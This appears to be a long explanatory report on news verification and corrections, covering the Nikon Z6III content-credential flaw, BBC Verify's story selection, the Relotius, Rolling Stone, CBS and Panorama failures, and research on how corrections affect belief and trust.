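The signer may also be a camera that signs images it shouldn't. Nikon (2024) announced that it was developing C2PA software for its Z6III camera, drawing on tests of how well the system fitted into news agencies' work. AFP had already tried the standard on a prototype Nikon camera. Nikon (2025) released the finished software on 27 August 2025 and promoted it as a way to increase "the credibility of images".

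A week later, a photographer named Adam Horshack had found a way around it. Nikon Rumors' *Major vulnerability in Nikon’s C2PA feature on the Z6 III* (2025) published his report on 3 September. The camera's multiple-exposure function blends several shots into one picture and lets the photographer use an existing file on the memory card as the first shot, even if that file came from a camera without credentials. According to PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025), the Z6III would still sign the combined picture, which then passed authentication checks.

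The trick takes little skill. One of the blending modes, "Lighten", keeps the brighter of the two shots at each point. If the second shot is completely black, for example because the lens cap is on, the first stays almost unchanged. The camera would then attach a new signature to somebody else's picture.

Nikon confirmed the problem on 4 September and suspended the service. Later that month it emailed users to say it would revoke the certificates. According to Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed*, this covered every certificate issued between the launch and the suspension, and users could no longer rely on the credentials in their pictures as proof of provenance. Revoking them all was the right decision, because nobody could tell from a signature whether the photographer had used the trick, but people who had used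 the camera honestly lost their proof too.

Some forgeries passed verification even after Nikon revoked the certificates. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) argued that the company could not repair the damage by itself, and heise online's *Photo news* agreed, since Horshack had shown that other checking sites still accepted the falsified images. Revoking a certificate only works if the verification software checks for revocations. A newsroom that relied on one of those sites would have been shown a valid credential for a picture whose certificate Nikon had revoked.

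The cryptographic signatures were genuine and the hashes matched, but Nikon's software had signed a picture without confirming that all of it came from the camera's own sensor. Nikon had tested the system with professional news agencies, but a user found the flaw within a week of release.

Credentials also often disappear before a file reaches the reader. Social media platforms usually compress uploaded files, which changes the hash, and many discard the attached data. In October 2025 *The Washington Post* uploaded an AI-generated video with Content Credentials to eight platforms. Only YouTube told viewers the video was artificial, and it put the notice in a description they had to open.

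The technology for signing pictures has spread beyond professional cameras. Google's Pixel 10 phones, which went on sale in 2025, attach credentials to photographs taken with the built-in camera app. But verification desks receive most of their material through platforms that lose these records. A missing credential is therefore almost no evidence that material is fake, because a genuine eyewitness video that has passed through a few apps will usually have none.

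Watermarks survive this process better. In June 2026 Full Fact (2026) investigated a copy of the *Guardian*'s website carrying a story about a television interview that never took place. The picture of the interview contained SynthID, a watermark that Google's AI tools add to the images they make. This was strong evidence that the picture was fake, but a missing watermark doesn't show that an image is real, because another company's AI tool may have made it.

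### Who decides what to check?

No desk can check everything, so editors have to choose. McCoy told the Lords committee on 20 May 2025 that Verify decided whether to cover a false story mainly by whether it was harming individuals and whether it had gone viral. The threshold exists because reporting on a rumour can spread it. The UGC Hub had the same worry years earlier and avoided asking Twitter users whether a story was true. Hamilton thought the BBC's interest alone "lends credence to the idea that it might be true".

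These tests are reasonable, but they leave a lot to the editors' judgement, and Verify's checks have more often covered international conflicts than British politics. *Towards more assertive impartiality?* (Cushion, 2024) found 26 stories with checks by Verify on the BBC's *News at Ten* from 1 January to 3 July 2024. Seventeen were about international conflicts and nine were about British politics. Only one of those nine, on the March budget, came before the general election campaign. During the campaign, Verify appeared in only six of a possible 35 programmes.

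A year later, Cushion and Ritchie found the same tendency in Verify Live. International stories made up 71% of coverage in the 244 posts they read. They argue that the BBC should use the team more often to check British politicians, not only at elections. When Verify did this in 2024, it found flaws in a Conservative claim that Labour would raise each household's taxes by £2,000, and the BBC's political editor called the claim "misleading" on air.

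The figures don't show that Verify's editors were avoiding domestic politics. As Cushion and Ritchie acknowledge, June 2025 was a month of major foreign news, including conflict in the Middle East and a plane crash in India. The study also doesn't establish how many British claims met Verify's own tests but went unchecked, and without that number one can't call the selection biased. The earlier *News at Ten* figures make it less likely that the pattern was peculiar to June, though 26 stories is a small sample.

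McCoy had given the BBC's reasons before the study appeared. She told the committee that much of Verify's work concerns places that journalists and camera crews cannot freely enter, so open-source investigation adds the most there. This is a good argument for assigning satellite specialists to Gaza or Ukraine instead of Westminster, where reporters can question ministers directly. It is a less convincing reason for seldom checking ministers' answers, because that work takes different skills, which Verify also has.

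Material is also selected before it reaches the desk. Baroness Fleet, a former journalist on the committee, objected that most footage from Gaza came from Hamas, and that Verify was therefore putting its name to propaganda. McCoy replied that the footage came from various sources, including people living there, and that the BBC credited sources when it knew who they were. She added that the BBC always describes the health ministry as Hamas-run.

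They were partly talking about different things. Verify can establish that a video shows a particular hospital on a particular night, whoever filmed it. But people on the ground decide what to film and release, and some have strong reasons to leave things out. Even a hundred authentic videos can mislead viewers about a war if nobody was able or willing to film the rest of it.

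## Why have established checking systems missed serious errors?

In December 2018 *Der Spiegel* announced that Claas Relotius, one of its most admired reporters, had been inventing people and scenes for years. The magazine's documentation department had passed his work. *Rolling Stone*, CBS and the BBC have also published or broadcast serious errors that their own checks should have caught, though the reasons differed somewhat in each case.

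### Claas Relotius and the documentation department

Relotius wrote or contributed to about 60 articles for the magazine and its website and won around 40 awards. Most of the articles were reportage, in which the writer describes scenes he has witnessed and people he has met. Fehrle, one of three people the magazine appointed to investigate, writes in *The Relotius Scandal* that almost all of them were incorrect or completely made up.

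Columbia Journalism Review's *How Der Spiegel was deceived by a fabulist* (2019) describes several of Relotius's inventions. In a prize-winning story about Syrian orphans in Turkey, he wrote that a boy had seen a firing squad shoot his father and had buried his mother by hand. The father had disappeared, but no firing squad had shot him, and the mother was alive and working in a furniture store. Relotius also spent 38 days in Fergus Falls, Minnesota, to write about a town that had voted for Donald Trump. He invented some of the residents in his story and made up names, jobs and illnesses for others. He also made up a phone call with the parents of the American football player Colin Kaepernick.

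*Der Spiegel* at first explained that its checkers could confirm small facts but not the kind of scene Relotius wrote. In its English account, quoted in the blog post *Advice for Der Spiegel*, the magazine said that the problems lay in his "on-the-ground reporting" and that such work rests on the editors' trust in the reporter. Clemens Höges, a senior editor, argued that it is hard to verify what a man in the desert did one night.

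The magazine's rules made this harder still by requiring less checking of places and social settings in reportage than of statements in a news story. A spokesman also said that checkers did not contact the subjects of articles, although the department's former head had said they often spoke to sources. Relotius took advantage of this. He told the checker that something did not need looking up because the local police had confirmed it, and drew his attention to trivial points instead. He claimed to have mislaid recordings, and set up false email addresses and Facebook accounts for people he had invented.

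But the explanation covers only part of the failure. Schuler's *Telling it like it is* points out that the Fergus Falls article got distances, the landscape and the percentage of Trump voters wrong. A checker in Hamburg could have looked these up. When the documentation department rechecked Relotius's articles, it found many factual errors that its checker had missed.

That checker had handled nearly everything from the magazine's Society section since 2001, wherever the story was set. Other sections had specialists, but he seldom asked them for help. Colleagues had noticed that his manuscripts were "white", meaning he had corrected very little. In January 2019 the department's leaders concluded that very careful checking could have exposed the fabrications if the checker had doubted Relotius's assurances in the first place.

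### How Juan Moreno proved the fraud

In November 2018 Relotius worked on a story with Juan Moreno, a freelance reporter. Moreno followed Central American migrants in Mexico, and Relotius described an Arizona militia that supposedly hunted them. The investigating commission reconstructed what happened next almost day by day in its final report, which *Der Spiegel* published on 25 May 2019.

On the evening of 14 November, Moreno saw the layout with its photographs and began searching American news sites. The militiaman whom Relotius called Chris Jaeger appeared in *The New York Times* as Chris Maloof. Moreno warned the checker, who told him the next day that he had to believe the author. On 16 November, Moreno phoned Matthias Geyer, the head of the Society section. Geyer recalls telling Moreno that he was either executing a colleague or executing himself.

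Two days later, Moreno sent Geyer written evidence, including Maloof's Instagram profile. The commission thought anyone in charge could have exposed Relotius at this point by messaging Maloof or phoning the photographer. Instead, the editors gave Moreno's email to Relotius and asked him for a written reply. They did not show Moreno the reply, which contained further inventions, until 10 December. They also put off a meeting because Relotius was about to go on holiday. On 30 November the magazine published a cover story on climate change for which Relotius had written three passages set on the Pacific island of Kiribati, where he had never been.

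That same day Moreno, on his own initiative, drove about 700 kilometres from Las Vegas to meet Tim Foley, another of the supposed militia characters. He showed Foley a photograph of Relotius, and Foley said on camera that he did not know him. Maloof said the same four days later and held up his hands, which did not have the tattoos Relotius had described.

When the editors showed Relotius the videos on 9 December, he showed them an email on his phone from Foley's wife that seemed to confirm he had met her husband. She had actually written to ask how he could publish a long story about the militia without having been there, and he had altered the text. Ullrich Fichtner, who was due to become one of the magazine's chief editors, thought the email cast doubt on the videos. To show how little an email proved, Moreno had a friend write "We killed three Mexicans today" to the newsroom from a new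 account whose address differed by one digit from a supposed militiaman's.

Moreno also suggested looking for the genuine email in Relotius's mailbox. Özlem Gezer, another head of the section, got Relotius to talk on the night of 12 December. The magazine then opened his work account and found the genuine email, and he confessed that afternoon.

Fichtner told the commission that he had been weighing a colleague with a clean record against two dubious men, and could not know what Moreno had said to them before filming. This is a reasonable objection to the videos, but it does not explain why no editor had phoned anybody in the three weeks before the videos arrived. Fehrle writes that people suspected Moreno of jealousy. Moreno was a freelancer whom the magazine could drop at almost any time, and after his first call to Geyer he thought it had dropped him.

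### What the commission found and proposed

The commission consisted of Fehrle, an outsider, and two editors from the magazine. It was not fully independent, because one of the editors, Höges, had helped look into Moreno's accusations in December. It still severely criticized the conduct of Höges's colleagues. It found no sign that anyone had known of the fraud, but it identified two clear warnings before Moreno's.

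In November 2015 a reader used Google to check a Relotius story about an Englishwoman whose vase turned out to be a First World War grenade, then emailed the chief editor's office a detailed list of errors. The office forwarded the email to the chief editor and to Geyer, but the reader never received an answer. Geyer did not remember the message and could not find it in his account.

In April 2017 journalists from Spiegel TV went to Iraq to film one of two brothers who, according to Relotius, had been suicide bombers for Islamic State. They found the boy, but he was in a different prison and the other boy was apparently not his brother. Relotius came to the editing room, explained away the discrepancies, and persuaded the film's author to change the boy's name to the one in Relotius's article. The TV journalists did not pursue what they had found, partly because they assumed that the documentation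 department had checked the story, although its checker had not been to Iraq.

Relotius also made complaints less likely to reach anyone else. He often kept critical letters out of the magazine, and he tried to influence or prevent the translation of six articles for its English service, where the people he described might have read them. In July 2018 a reader sent him an annotated copy of his story about executions in the United States and said she suspected he had invented it. He seemed so grateful for her interest that she ended up believing him.

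The editors' admiration for Relotius had also helped him. One member of the section described him as the talent of a century, and Fichtner admitted that an editor who receives such a text is pleased and does not first look for reasons to doubt it. One fact-checker told the commission that staff were supposed to report careless colleagues to the head of the section, but that nobody did.

The department had already begun to assign specialists to the Society section's articles. The commission also proposed a weekly draw. The article on a randomly chosen page would get an extended check, for which the author would have to hand over notes, photographs, recordings and the contact details of people in the story. A second draw would select an article to go entirely unchecked, because some staff suspected that the department made writers lazy. This would at least force writers to work as if no one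 were going to correct them, though it is a strange remedy for a magazine that had just printed years of fabricated articles. The commission also wanted section heads to take over from authors in handling reports of errors.

Three years later, Fehrle wrote that the magazine had adopted stricter rules on documenting research and set up an ombuds office to follow up tips. The office consisted of the head of the legal department, a fact-checker and the head of news. She believes a similar fraud is practically impossible if staff keep to the rules. Staff may well not, because the magazine already required authors to mark their sources on the manuscript, and the commission found that they did not always do so.

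The checker left the magazine at his own request. Fichtner and Geyer lost their promised promotions but stayed on with "special tasks", as Columbia Journalism Review's *Changes at Der Spiegel, soul-searching in German media* (2019) reported.

### *Rolling Stone* and its single source

On 19 November 2014, *Rolling Stone* published "A Rape on Campus", in which a student named Jackie said seven men had raped her at a University of Virginia fraternity house. The magazine effectively withdrew her account on 5 December, and the police later found no substantive basis for it. Coronel, Coll and Kravitz (2015), from Columbia University's journalism school, examined what had gone wrong at the request of the magazine's managing editor, Will Dana. They published their findings in *Rolling Stone and UVA* on 5 April 2015, and Dana formally retracted the article.

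The full text, also published by Columbia Journalism Review as *Rolling Stone's investigation*, shows how much the writer, Sabrina Rubin Erdely, depended on Jackie. Jackie said that three friends had met her soon after the attack and that one of them, Ryan, had angrily refused to speak to the magazine. Erdely never contacted any of them. Ryan told the investigators that the refusal "never happened", and all three said they would have talked to her.

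Erdely also gave the fraternity too little detail to investigate the allegation and did not try hard enough to find the man Jackie accused of arranging the attack. MPR News' *Rolling Stone rape story a failure of journalism* (2015) counts these among the three major flaws in the reporting. Fortune's *Rolling Stone retracts rape story* (2015) points out that, with the full details, the fraternity could have replied that it held no party that night. Dana did not know that his staff had never confirmed that the accused man existed.

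Rolling Stone had professional fact-checkers, and one of them spent more than four hours on the phone with Jackie, going over her whole account. Jackie corrected some details, and the checker had no doubts afterward. But the call could show only that Jackie told the story consistently. A former suitemate confirmed that, a few months after the date of the alleged attack, Jackie had spoken of a gang rape, but the suitemate also knew only what Jackie had told her.

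The checker did notice the problem with the friends, noting on a draft that nobody had interviewed Ryan and asking whether his words could be confirmed with him. The editors decided to go ahead without telling readers that he had not been interviewed. The checker questioned who had said what but did not doubt the rape itself, so it is wrong to say, as people sometimes do, that the editors overrode a checker who disbelieved the story.

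Columbia's investigators blamed the magazine's methods and said a lack of money was not the cause. They also thought the checkers should have been more assertive, according to the Associated Press (2015). However, PressThink's *Rolling Stone's "A Rape on Campus"* (2015) notes that the magazine's editors and the head of its checking department saw no need to change their system. This is hard to reconcile with Dana's own description of the episode as "an institutional failure".

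### CBS and documents without an origin

On 8 September 2004 the CBS programme *60 Minutes Wednesday* presented memos suggesting that George W. Bush had received special treatment in the Texas Air National Guard during the Vietnam War. The memos supposedly came from the files of his late commander. CBS had only copies, which it got from Bill Burkett, a retired Guard officer. Examiners could not test the ink or paper without the originals, so it was especially important to find out where the copies came from. Burkett named a man as his source, but CBS aired the story without interviewing that man, and Burkett later admitted that he had named the wrong person.

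CBS commissioned a review from Dick Thornburgh, a former US attorney general, and Louis Boccardi, a former head of the Associated Press. Their 224-page report, released on 10 January 2005, found that the journalists had repeatedly failed to meet basic standards and had then defended the story with misleading statements. CBS fired the producer, Mary Mapes, and demanded the resignations of three news executives, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Independent review of CBS Bush report scathing*.

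PBS (2005) reported that Andrew Heyward, the president of CBS News, had urged caution before the broadcast and asked for better evidence after it. But his division defended the story for 12 days. In Columbia Journalism Review's *All the News That's Fit to Spin* (2005), the network's chief executive, Leslie Moonves, complains that management "circled the wagons" and let the people whose work was in question help defend the story.

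The media lawyer James Goodale attacked the review in *The Flawed Report on Dan Rather* (*The New York Review of Books*, 2005). Rather was the programme's presenter. Thornburgh and Boccardi did not settle whether the memos were forgeries, but this does little to help CBS, because the network had told viewers that the memos were authentic and could not show that they were.

### The BBC and the edited Trump speech

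A week before the 2024 American election, the BBC's *Panorama* showed Donald Trump addressing his supporters on 6 January 2021, the day of the attack on the Capitol. The programme's makers had joined two passages that he spoke more than 50 minutes apart, which made him seem to tell the crowd that he would walk to the Capitol with them and that they would fight.

Anyone could have found the problem by comparing the edit with public recordings of the whole speech. An editorial adviser inside the BBC found it during a review of the broadcaster's election coverage. The BBC's standards committee, which includes board members, discussed the review in January and May 2025. BBC News executives defended the edit, and the committee did not insist on a correction.

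Michael Prescott, an independent adviser to the committee, left that summer and sent the board a long memo about this and other complaints. *The Daily Telegraph* obtained it and began publishing its contents on 3 November. Six days later the director-general, Tim Davie, and the head of BBC News, Deborah Turness, resigned. On 10 November the BBC's chairman, Samir Shah, told a parliamentary committee that the edit had given the impression of a direct call for violent action, and apologised. He said the BBC had not pursued the matter earlier because few viewers had complained and the election was over, neither of which affects whether the clip was misleading.

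### What the failures have in common

In the first three cases, the checkers got their evidence from someone with an interest in the story. *Der Spiegel*'s checker relied on Relotius. *Rolling Stone*'s checker did better by consulting someone besides the writer, but that was only Jackie. CBS relied on the man who had brought it the memos. The BBC had the complete speech and still made an error, so independent evidence does not prevent errors if the people who have it decide the result is acceptable.

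The same three organisations also treated consistency as corroboration. Jackie's account stayed much the same over several interviews, and CBS's producer thought the memos fitted the official record of Bush's service. But a forger can make memos fit the record by reading it first. Agreement from a second source is useful only if that source could have disagreed. Ryan, for example, would have contradicted Jackie's account if asked.

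A reporter's past success lowered scrutiny most obviously at *Der Spiegel*, where colleagues told the commission they had thought Relotius was just better than they were, or luckier. Dana likewise considered Erdely very thorough, and Mapes had recently helped to reveal the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib, but the effect of reputation is harder to judge in these American cases. Editors have good reason to trust reporters with strong records, most of whom never cause a scandal. Reputation does not seem to explain the BBC's edit.

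Moreno could go only to the editors who had promoted Relotius, and the *Rolling Stone* checker raised questions with the people who had already decided to do without the answers. Dissenters need a route past their line managers, but having one was not enough at the BBC. Its advisers took their objection to a committee at the top of the organisation twice, and ten months passed between the first discussion and the apology. Nobody had the duty to decide whether the programme was wrong and, if so, to correct it.

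### Mistakes and deception

Defenders of newsroom checking reply that it removes many honest errors and that nobody designed it to catch a determined fraud. They are largely right. The commission credited *Der Spiegel*'s documentation department with decades of very reliable work, and the student who counted its changes to a single issue found hundreds of corrected mistakes. Honest writers help the checker, because if they copy a date wrongly, they usually also hand over the document with the right one. Someone like Relotius chooses or fabricates what the checker sees and knows which parts the checker will look up.

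But the defence applies to few cases other than his. Erdely believed her story, the CBS journalists could have looked for the origin of the memos before the broadcast, and the BBC's problem was an edit its own adviser had identified.

To catch deception, a checker needs evidence that the author did not select. Lucas Graves, a journalism researcher, suggested in the Bangor Daily News (2018) that newsrooms should routinely contact some sources after publication, even when nobody has objected, because few people complain. Claas Relotius, who fabricated stories for Der Spiegel, mostly wrote about people abroad who were unlikely to see the magazine.

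The commission's weekly draw would also work partly as a deterrent. If every article had a one-in-fifty chance of an extended check, the probability of selecting at least one of a writer's 60 articles would be 1 − 0.98⁶⁰, or about 70%. But the checker would still ask the author for phone numbers and email addresses, and Relotius had made up email addresses before. Moreno got his proof by finding Foley himself and showing him a photograph.

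## How do newsrooms correct errors, and do corrections work?

Newsrooms can't catch every mistake before publication, so they also need rules for correcting published stories. According to Nieman Reports, Craig Silverman credits A. M. Rosenthal, a former executive editor of *The New York Times*, with creating the modern newspaper correction in the 1970s. The *Times*, the Associated Press (AP) and the BBC now follow published rules on when and how to admit a mistake.

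### Corrections, clarifications, editors' notes and retractions

The *Times* publishes a correction for any factual error, however small. One correction included the words "They were crab apples, not cranberries." Philip Corbett, then the paper's standards editor, said in CJR's *New York Times public editor* (2020) that a small mistake can make readers trust the rest of a story less.

iMediaEthics' *NYT Corrects Milli-versus Mega-* reprints a longer example. It opens with "A critic's notebook article on Monday", so that readers can find the article. It then says that the article "described incorrectly" how quickly a Broadway audience had stood up to applaud. Finally, it gives the right version beside the wrong one: the ovation came "within a millisecond — one-thousandth of a second — not a megasecond". (A megasecond is about eleven and a half days.)

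The notice doesn't explain how the mistake happened, and few corrections do. According to a summary in the Wilson Quarterly, Bugeja and Peterson, two journalism researchers at Iowa State University, studied published corrections. Only 30% specified when the error had occurred, very few described how, and almost none said what the newspaper would do to prevent another.

A clarification adds information to a story that was accurate but incomplete or easy to misread. Rose (2024), in an investigation for UnHerd, gives an example from BBC Verify. A report on the deaths of 112 people around an aid convoy in Gaza relied on an eyewitness, and 12 days later the BBC added that he worked for a Lebanese television station sympathetic to groups fighting Israel. The AP forbids its staff to use "clarifies" when they are correcting a factual error, presumably because the word makes the error sound less embarrassing.

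An editors' note deals with fairness or judgement. Corbett's examples were a reporter who did not ask somebody for a response and a story that left readers with the wrong impression. In June 2020 the *Times* used a note to say that an opinion article by Senator Tom Cotton "fell short of our standards and should not have been published". Other organisations distinguish between corrections and notes differently. The AP issued a correction, reprinted by The Washington Times, because a story about Michael Jordan's wedding had failed to say that his manager supplied the details.

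In a retraction, a newsroom withdraws a whole story or its central claim, as *Rolling Stone* did with "A Rape on Campus". In February 2024, BBC Verify reported that drivers in ethnically diverse areas of Britain paid an "ethnicity penalty" on car insurance. Seven months later, the BBC replaced the article with a statement that its data did not establish why premiums there were higher.

These categories can help a newsroom avoid a larger admission. In October 2019 the *Times* reporter Rukmini Callimachi wrote that the leader of Islamic State had paid a rival group to hide him, and cited eight receipts. According to her article, an independent researcher, Aymenn Jawad al-Tamimi, had reviewed all eight and found no sign of forgery. He had seen only four, and when he saw the rest he concluded that none of the eight was authentic. The *Times* corrected the number, added an editors' note about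 the dispute and published a second article on it. But the original article still said that he had reviewed four receipts and thought they did not look forged, even though he had since changed his mind.

### Where the notice appears, and the rule against silent changes

The Associated Press' (AP) *Telling the Story* requires the agency's journalists to report serious errors, their own or a colleague's, to a supervising editor as soon as possible. Editors then overwrite the online story and add a notice at the bottom, which they must label a correction. Because other news organisations republish AP stories, the agency also alerts their editors. If the error is from a previous day, AP asks everyone who used the story to carry the correction too.

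Broadcasters cannot attach a note to a programme viewers have already watched. The AP tries to correct a live broadcast within the same programme. The BBC is subject to the code of Ofcom, Britain's broadcasting regulator. Ofcom's *BBC News at Six, BBC 1, 26 February 2021, 1800* (2022) quotes the code, which says that broadcasters should normally acknowledge and correct significant mistakes in news "on air quickly". Ofcom has less power over the BBC's website. Its *BBC Online Material* explains that readers must complain to the BBC first and can then ask Ofcom for an opinion, which Ofcom cannot enforce. In 2012 the BBC announced a corrections page and a chief complaints editor (Poynter, 2012).

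Critics often complain that newspapers bury corrections. IPSO (2024), a British press regulator, commissioned research from the University of Sheffield, which found that at newspapers with a regular corrections column on page two, 90% of corrections appeared on a more prominent page than the original article. But page number is a poor measure of prominence, because a short paragraph on page two attracts much less attention than a large headline on page five. Tom Kearney, an American editor interviewed by the Concord Monitor (2025), thinks a correction should have the same weight as the original article, and once ran a large correction on his front page.

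A newsroom can fix an online article without telling readers. The *Times* forbids this for factual errors, even if an editor notices the mistake moments after publication ("There is no five-second rule"), because a reader may already have copied or shared it. AI labs face the same temptation to edit system cards silently, but some add changelogs.

However, the rule leaves the newsroom to judge which of its own edits involve an error. The *Times* told the newsletter Saving Journalism, for its article *What Happens When The NYT and The New Yorker Make Mistakes*, that it regularly edits live articles and adds a note only if the edit involves an error. Margaret Sullivan, a former public editor of the *Times*, proposed a broader test in a guide by the Online News Association. She said readers deserve to know whenever a story has changed substantially.

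Newsrooms also disagree about whether a correction should repeat the mistake. Reuters will say that it misspelled a name without printing the misspelling, while the *Times* and *The Wall Street Journal* normally include the error. Editors used to fear that repeating an error would do more damage. According to CJR's *To repeat or not to repeat?*, Allan Siegal, a former standards editor of the *Times*, argued that readers want to know how wrong the story was. Siegal seems to be right, since a reader who remembers "eight receipts" and then sees only "four" cannot tell whether the newspaper has corrected the number.

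### Who handles complaints?

At the *Times* in 2020, Corbett and a corrections editor, Rogene Jacquette, read the emails that readers sent to report errors. A standards editor like Corbett can have a story changed the same day, but works for the editors whose decisions readers are complaining about.

He also depends on reporters to admit their mistakes. The American Press Institute warns that journalists who fear punishment may hide them, and it quotes the *Times*'s guidelines, which praise any writer who "volunteers a correction of his or her own published story". But the Center for Journalism Ethics' *Correcting the record* reports that many newsrooms have corrections policies that their own reporters don't know about.

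A readers' editor handles complaints on the readers' behalf and is more independent. In 1997 *The Guardian* appointed Ian Mayes as the first readers' editor at a British newspaper. According to Press Gazette's *Writing wrongs* (2007), he dealt with 90,000 complaints and published 14,000 corrections in about ten years. The Christian Science Monitor's *Finding the funny side of correction* quotes a funny one, which corrected a report that "Wales thrashed France" in a rugby match France had won 36–3.

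The readers' editor does not publish a formal notice for every complaint. Paul Chadwick, who later held the post, listed his considerations in iMediaEthics' *What gets a correction?*, including how much harm the error could do, how prominent the article was, how much time has passed, and the risk to the newspaper's reputation if it does nothing.

The *Times* created a similar post, the public editor, in 2003. That year it admitted that its reporter Jayson Blair had invented and plagiarised material in dozens of stories. People he had written about had noticed false details, but many had not complained, in some cases because they assumed the newspaper would not care. An internal committee led by Siegal recommended appointing someone to handle such complaints from readers. The public editor worked outside the newsroom's chain of command and criticised the newspaper in a column in its own pages,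 but could not order a correction.

In 2017 the publisher of the New York Times, Arthur Sulzberger Jr., abolished the post of public editor. He argued that readers online had together become a more vigilant watchdog than one person could be, and that the newspaper should listen to them directly. Opponents replied that people on Twitter can criticise an editor but cannot make him explain himself. A public editor could at least go into the newsroom and ask for an explanation. CJR's *A Rare Peek at Why Errors Occur* (2009) describes how Clark Hoyt used his column in January 2009 to trace how three departments had each let an error through.

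The experience of Glenn Kessler, the head of *The Washington Post*'s fact-checking team, gives some support to each side. On 2 October 2019 he tweeted that a front-page *Times* story had misdescribed a trip by Joe Biden to Ukraine, including its date, and he tweeted about it again in November. The *Times* corrected the date on 16 November, seven hours after he posted a thread that went viral, and said nobody there had known of his earlier criticism. If Sulzberger's online watchdogs need a viral thread to get the paper's attention, most readers have little chance of getting it. But the *Times* had also taken three weeks to correct an error that Kessler exposed in December 2015, when it still had a public editor. The better argument for having a public editor is that someone with access to the newsroom can find out why errors happen, which outsiders rarely can.

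### How many errors do newspapers correct?

A newspaper's corrections column lists only the errors it has admitted. To estimate the rest, researchers since 1936 have sent published articles to people named in them and asked what was wrong. *News Accuracy in Switzerland and Italy* (Porlezza, Maier and Russ-Mohl, 2012) describes the largest such survey. Scott Maier of the University of Oregon sent out 4,800 articles from 14 American newspapers and received 3,287 replies. Respondents reported factual errors in 48% of the stories, or 61% when more subjective complaints, such as misleading emphasis, are included. Stray lists eight surveys between 1936 and 2005, which all produced figures between 41% and 61%.

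The problem also exists outside America. In 2008, Porlezza and colleagues used much the same method and found factual errors in 60% of stories from five Swiss newspapers. They found errors in 52% of stories from five Italian newspapers, but only 15% of the Italian sources replied, so that figure is unreliable.

Maier then studied how often newspapers corrected their errors, and Jack Shafer reported the results in a Slate column. Sources had identified 2,615 factual errors in 1,220 stories from ten American newspapers. The newspapers corrected 23 of those stories, or less than 2%, and the one with the highest correction rate corrected only 4.2% of its flawed stories.

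Most sources never complained about the errors, and editors cannot correct errors they have not heard about. But 130 sources told Maier that they had asked for a correction, and those requests led to four corrections.

The main weakness of these surveys is that they take the source's word for what counts as an error. When Tillinghast put sources' complaints to the reporters for *Newspaper Errors*, the reporters disputed most of them. Misquotation was the most common error in Maier's larger survey, and a source who regrets a remark has a motive to claim the reporter misquoted it. Most of the errors in the corrections study were minor, such as a wrong age or job title.

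Even allowing for these objections, the newspapers corrected few of their flawed stories. If three quarters of the 1,220 stories were in fact correct, the 23 corrections would still cover only about 8% of the remaining 305. Researchers in Ireland checked 54 newspaper items themselves, rather than relying on sources' opinions, and found errors in 29, a rate close to the one in the American surveys. The data on corrections, however, are about twenty years old and come from printed newspapers. Newsrooms may correct errors more often today because web pages are easier to change.

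### What happens to belief and trust?

Editors have a financial reason to keep quiet about errors if corrections make readers trust them less. Freitag, Gochee and colleagues (2023) tested whether they do in *The Corrections Dilemma*. They recruited 2,862 Americans online and showed them an imitation Twitter feed with a post by the Canadian broadcaster CBC about a man who had supposedly left Toronto to become an Islamic State executioner. The real case was the basis of *Caliphate*, a *Times* podcast hosted by Callimachi, and both CBC and the *Times* had to retract their reporting on the man.

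The participants then saw a second feed, randomly assigned to contain a retraction by CBC, a critic's post questioning the story, both, or neither. They rated the accuracy of the claim and their trust in CBC, each on a four-point scale, before and after seeing this feed.

| Posts in the second feed | Change in accuracy of belief | Change in trust in CBC |
|---|---|---|
| CBC's retraction | +0.86 | −0.11 |
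| Critic's post | +0.16 | −0.06 |
| Retraction, then critic | +0.68 | −0.17 |
| Critic, then retraction | +0.57 | −0.14 |

Among participants who saw neither post, 63% thought the claim was somewhat or very accurate, compared with 53% of those who saw only the critic's post and 19% of those who saw only the retraction. Relative to the normal variation between people, the retraction changed belief more than seven times as much as it changed trust.

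The loss of trust was small, but an outlet could not avoid it by admitting its error before a critic pointed it out, since the order of the posts made no measurable difference. Admitting the error afterward did not help either, as participants who saw both posts trusted CBC about 0.1 points less than those who saw only the critic's. An editor who cared only about reputation would therefore stay silent whether or not a critic had already posted.

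Part of this loss of trust is probably deserved. Someone who learns that a broadcaster published a false story has good reason to trust it slightly less, and the participants who saw neither post trusted CBC more partly because nobody had told them about the error. Even so, in a 2018 survey by Gallup and the Knight Foundation, cited in PBS's *Be Transparent About Corrections*, 86% of respondents called quick and open correction "very important", though the question didn't measure how they would react to an actual correction.

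The experiment used one story, from a broadcaster that most Americans hardly know, and measured trust only minutes later. A reader who sees a newspaper correct itself for years might trust it more, as many editors believe, but Freitag and colleagues could not test this. They also studied a full retraction, while an earlier Swedish experiment they cite used a minor correction about the cost of a water park and found that it did not increase trust.

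Later research suggests that retractions are also harder to absorb than ordinary news. Gonçalves, Libgober and Willis (2023) found that people changed their beliefs about a third less after a retraction than after new evidence that should have had the same effect. For example, if a report had raised someone's confidence in a claim from 50% to 80%, retracting the report should return that confidence to 50% but would leave it at about 60%. The researchers favour the explanation that a retraction is harder to think through because it is information about other information. Gonçalves, Libgober and Willis (2025) found the same pattern across different groups of participants and versions of the experiment. If it also holds for news, a correction should say what is true as well as withdraw what was false.

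Two other studies suggest that people dislike corrections in general, including corrections of someone else's mistake. In experiments with 1,472 people in Chile, *Studying the downstream effects of fact-checking* found that political fact-checks made beliefs more accurate but reduced trust in news, especially when they contradicted a claim that suited the reader's politics. Stein and Meyersohn, in *Readers trust journalists less when they debunk rather than confirm claims*, found a similar reaction in two American studies. Some people may therefore have lost trust in CBC because they disliked hearing bad news, rather than because they thought less of its reporting.

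### Why a count of corrections is ambiguous

Critics often use a newsroom's own corrections as evidence against it. In an UnHerd article, Rose examined more than 200 BBC Verify stories published up to 5 October 2024 and counted 12 that were corrected, clarified or withdrawn, or about one in 20. Danny Cohen, a former director of BBC Television, told him this was "a very high number for any news organisation". *The Spectator* later cited Rose's count. UnHerd is critical of BBC Verify, and the rest of the article accuses the team of wasting money and of left-wing bias.

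The BBC rejected the calculation. It said that Rose had counted updates as corrections, and that it adds updates to show audiences its reasoning. His 12 cases do vary widely. The car insurance story's central claim was wrong, while the note about the Gaza witness's employer did not change what he said he had seen. In another case, Verify had reported that a mob of white men attacked a car carrying men "of Asian heritage", and the police later said the men in the car were Eastern European. Rose thinks this destroyed the point of the story, but the BBC stands by the rest of it.

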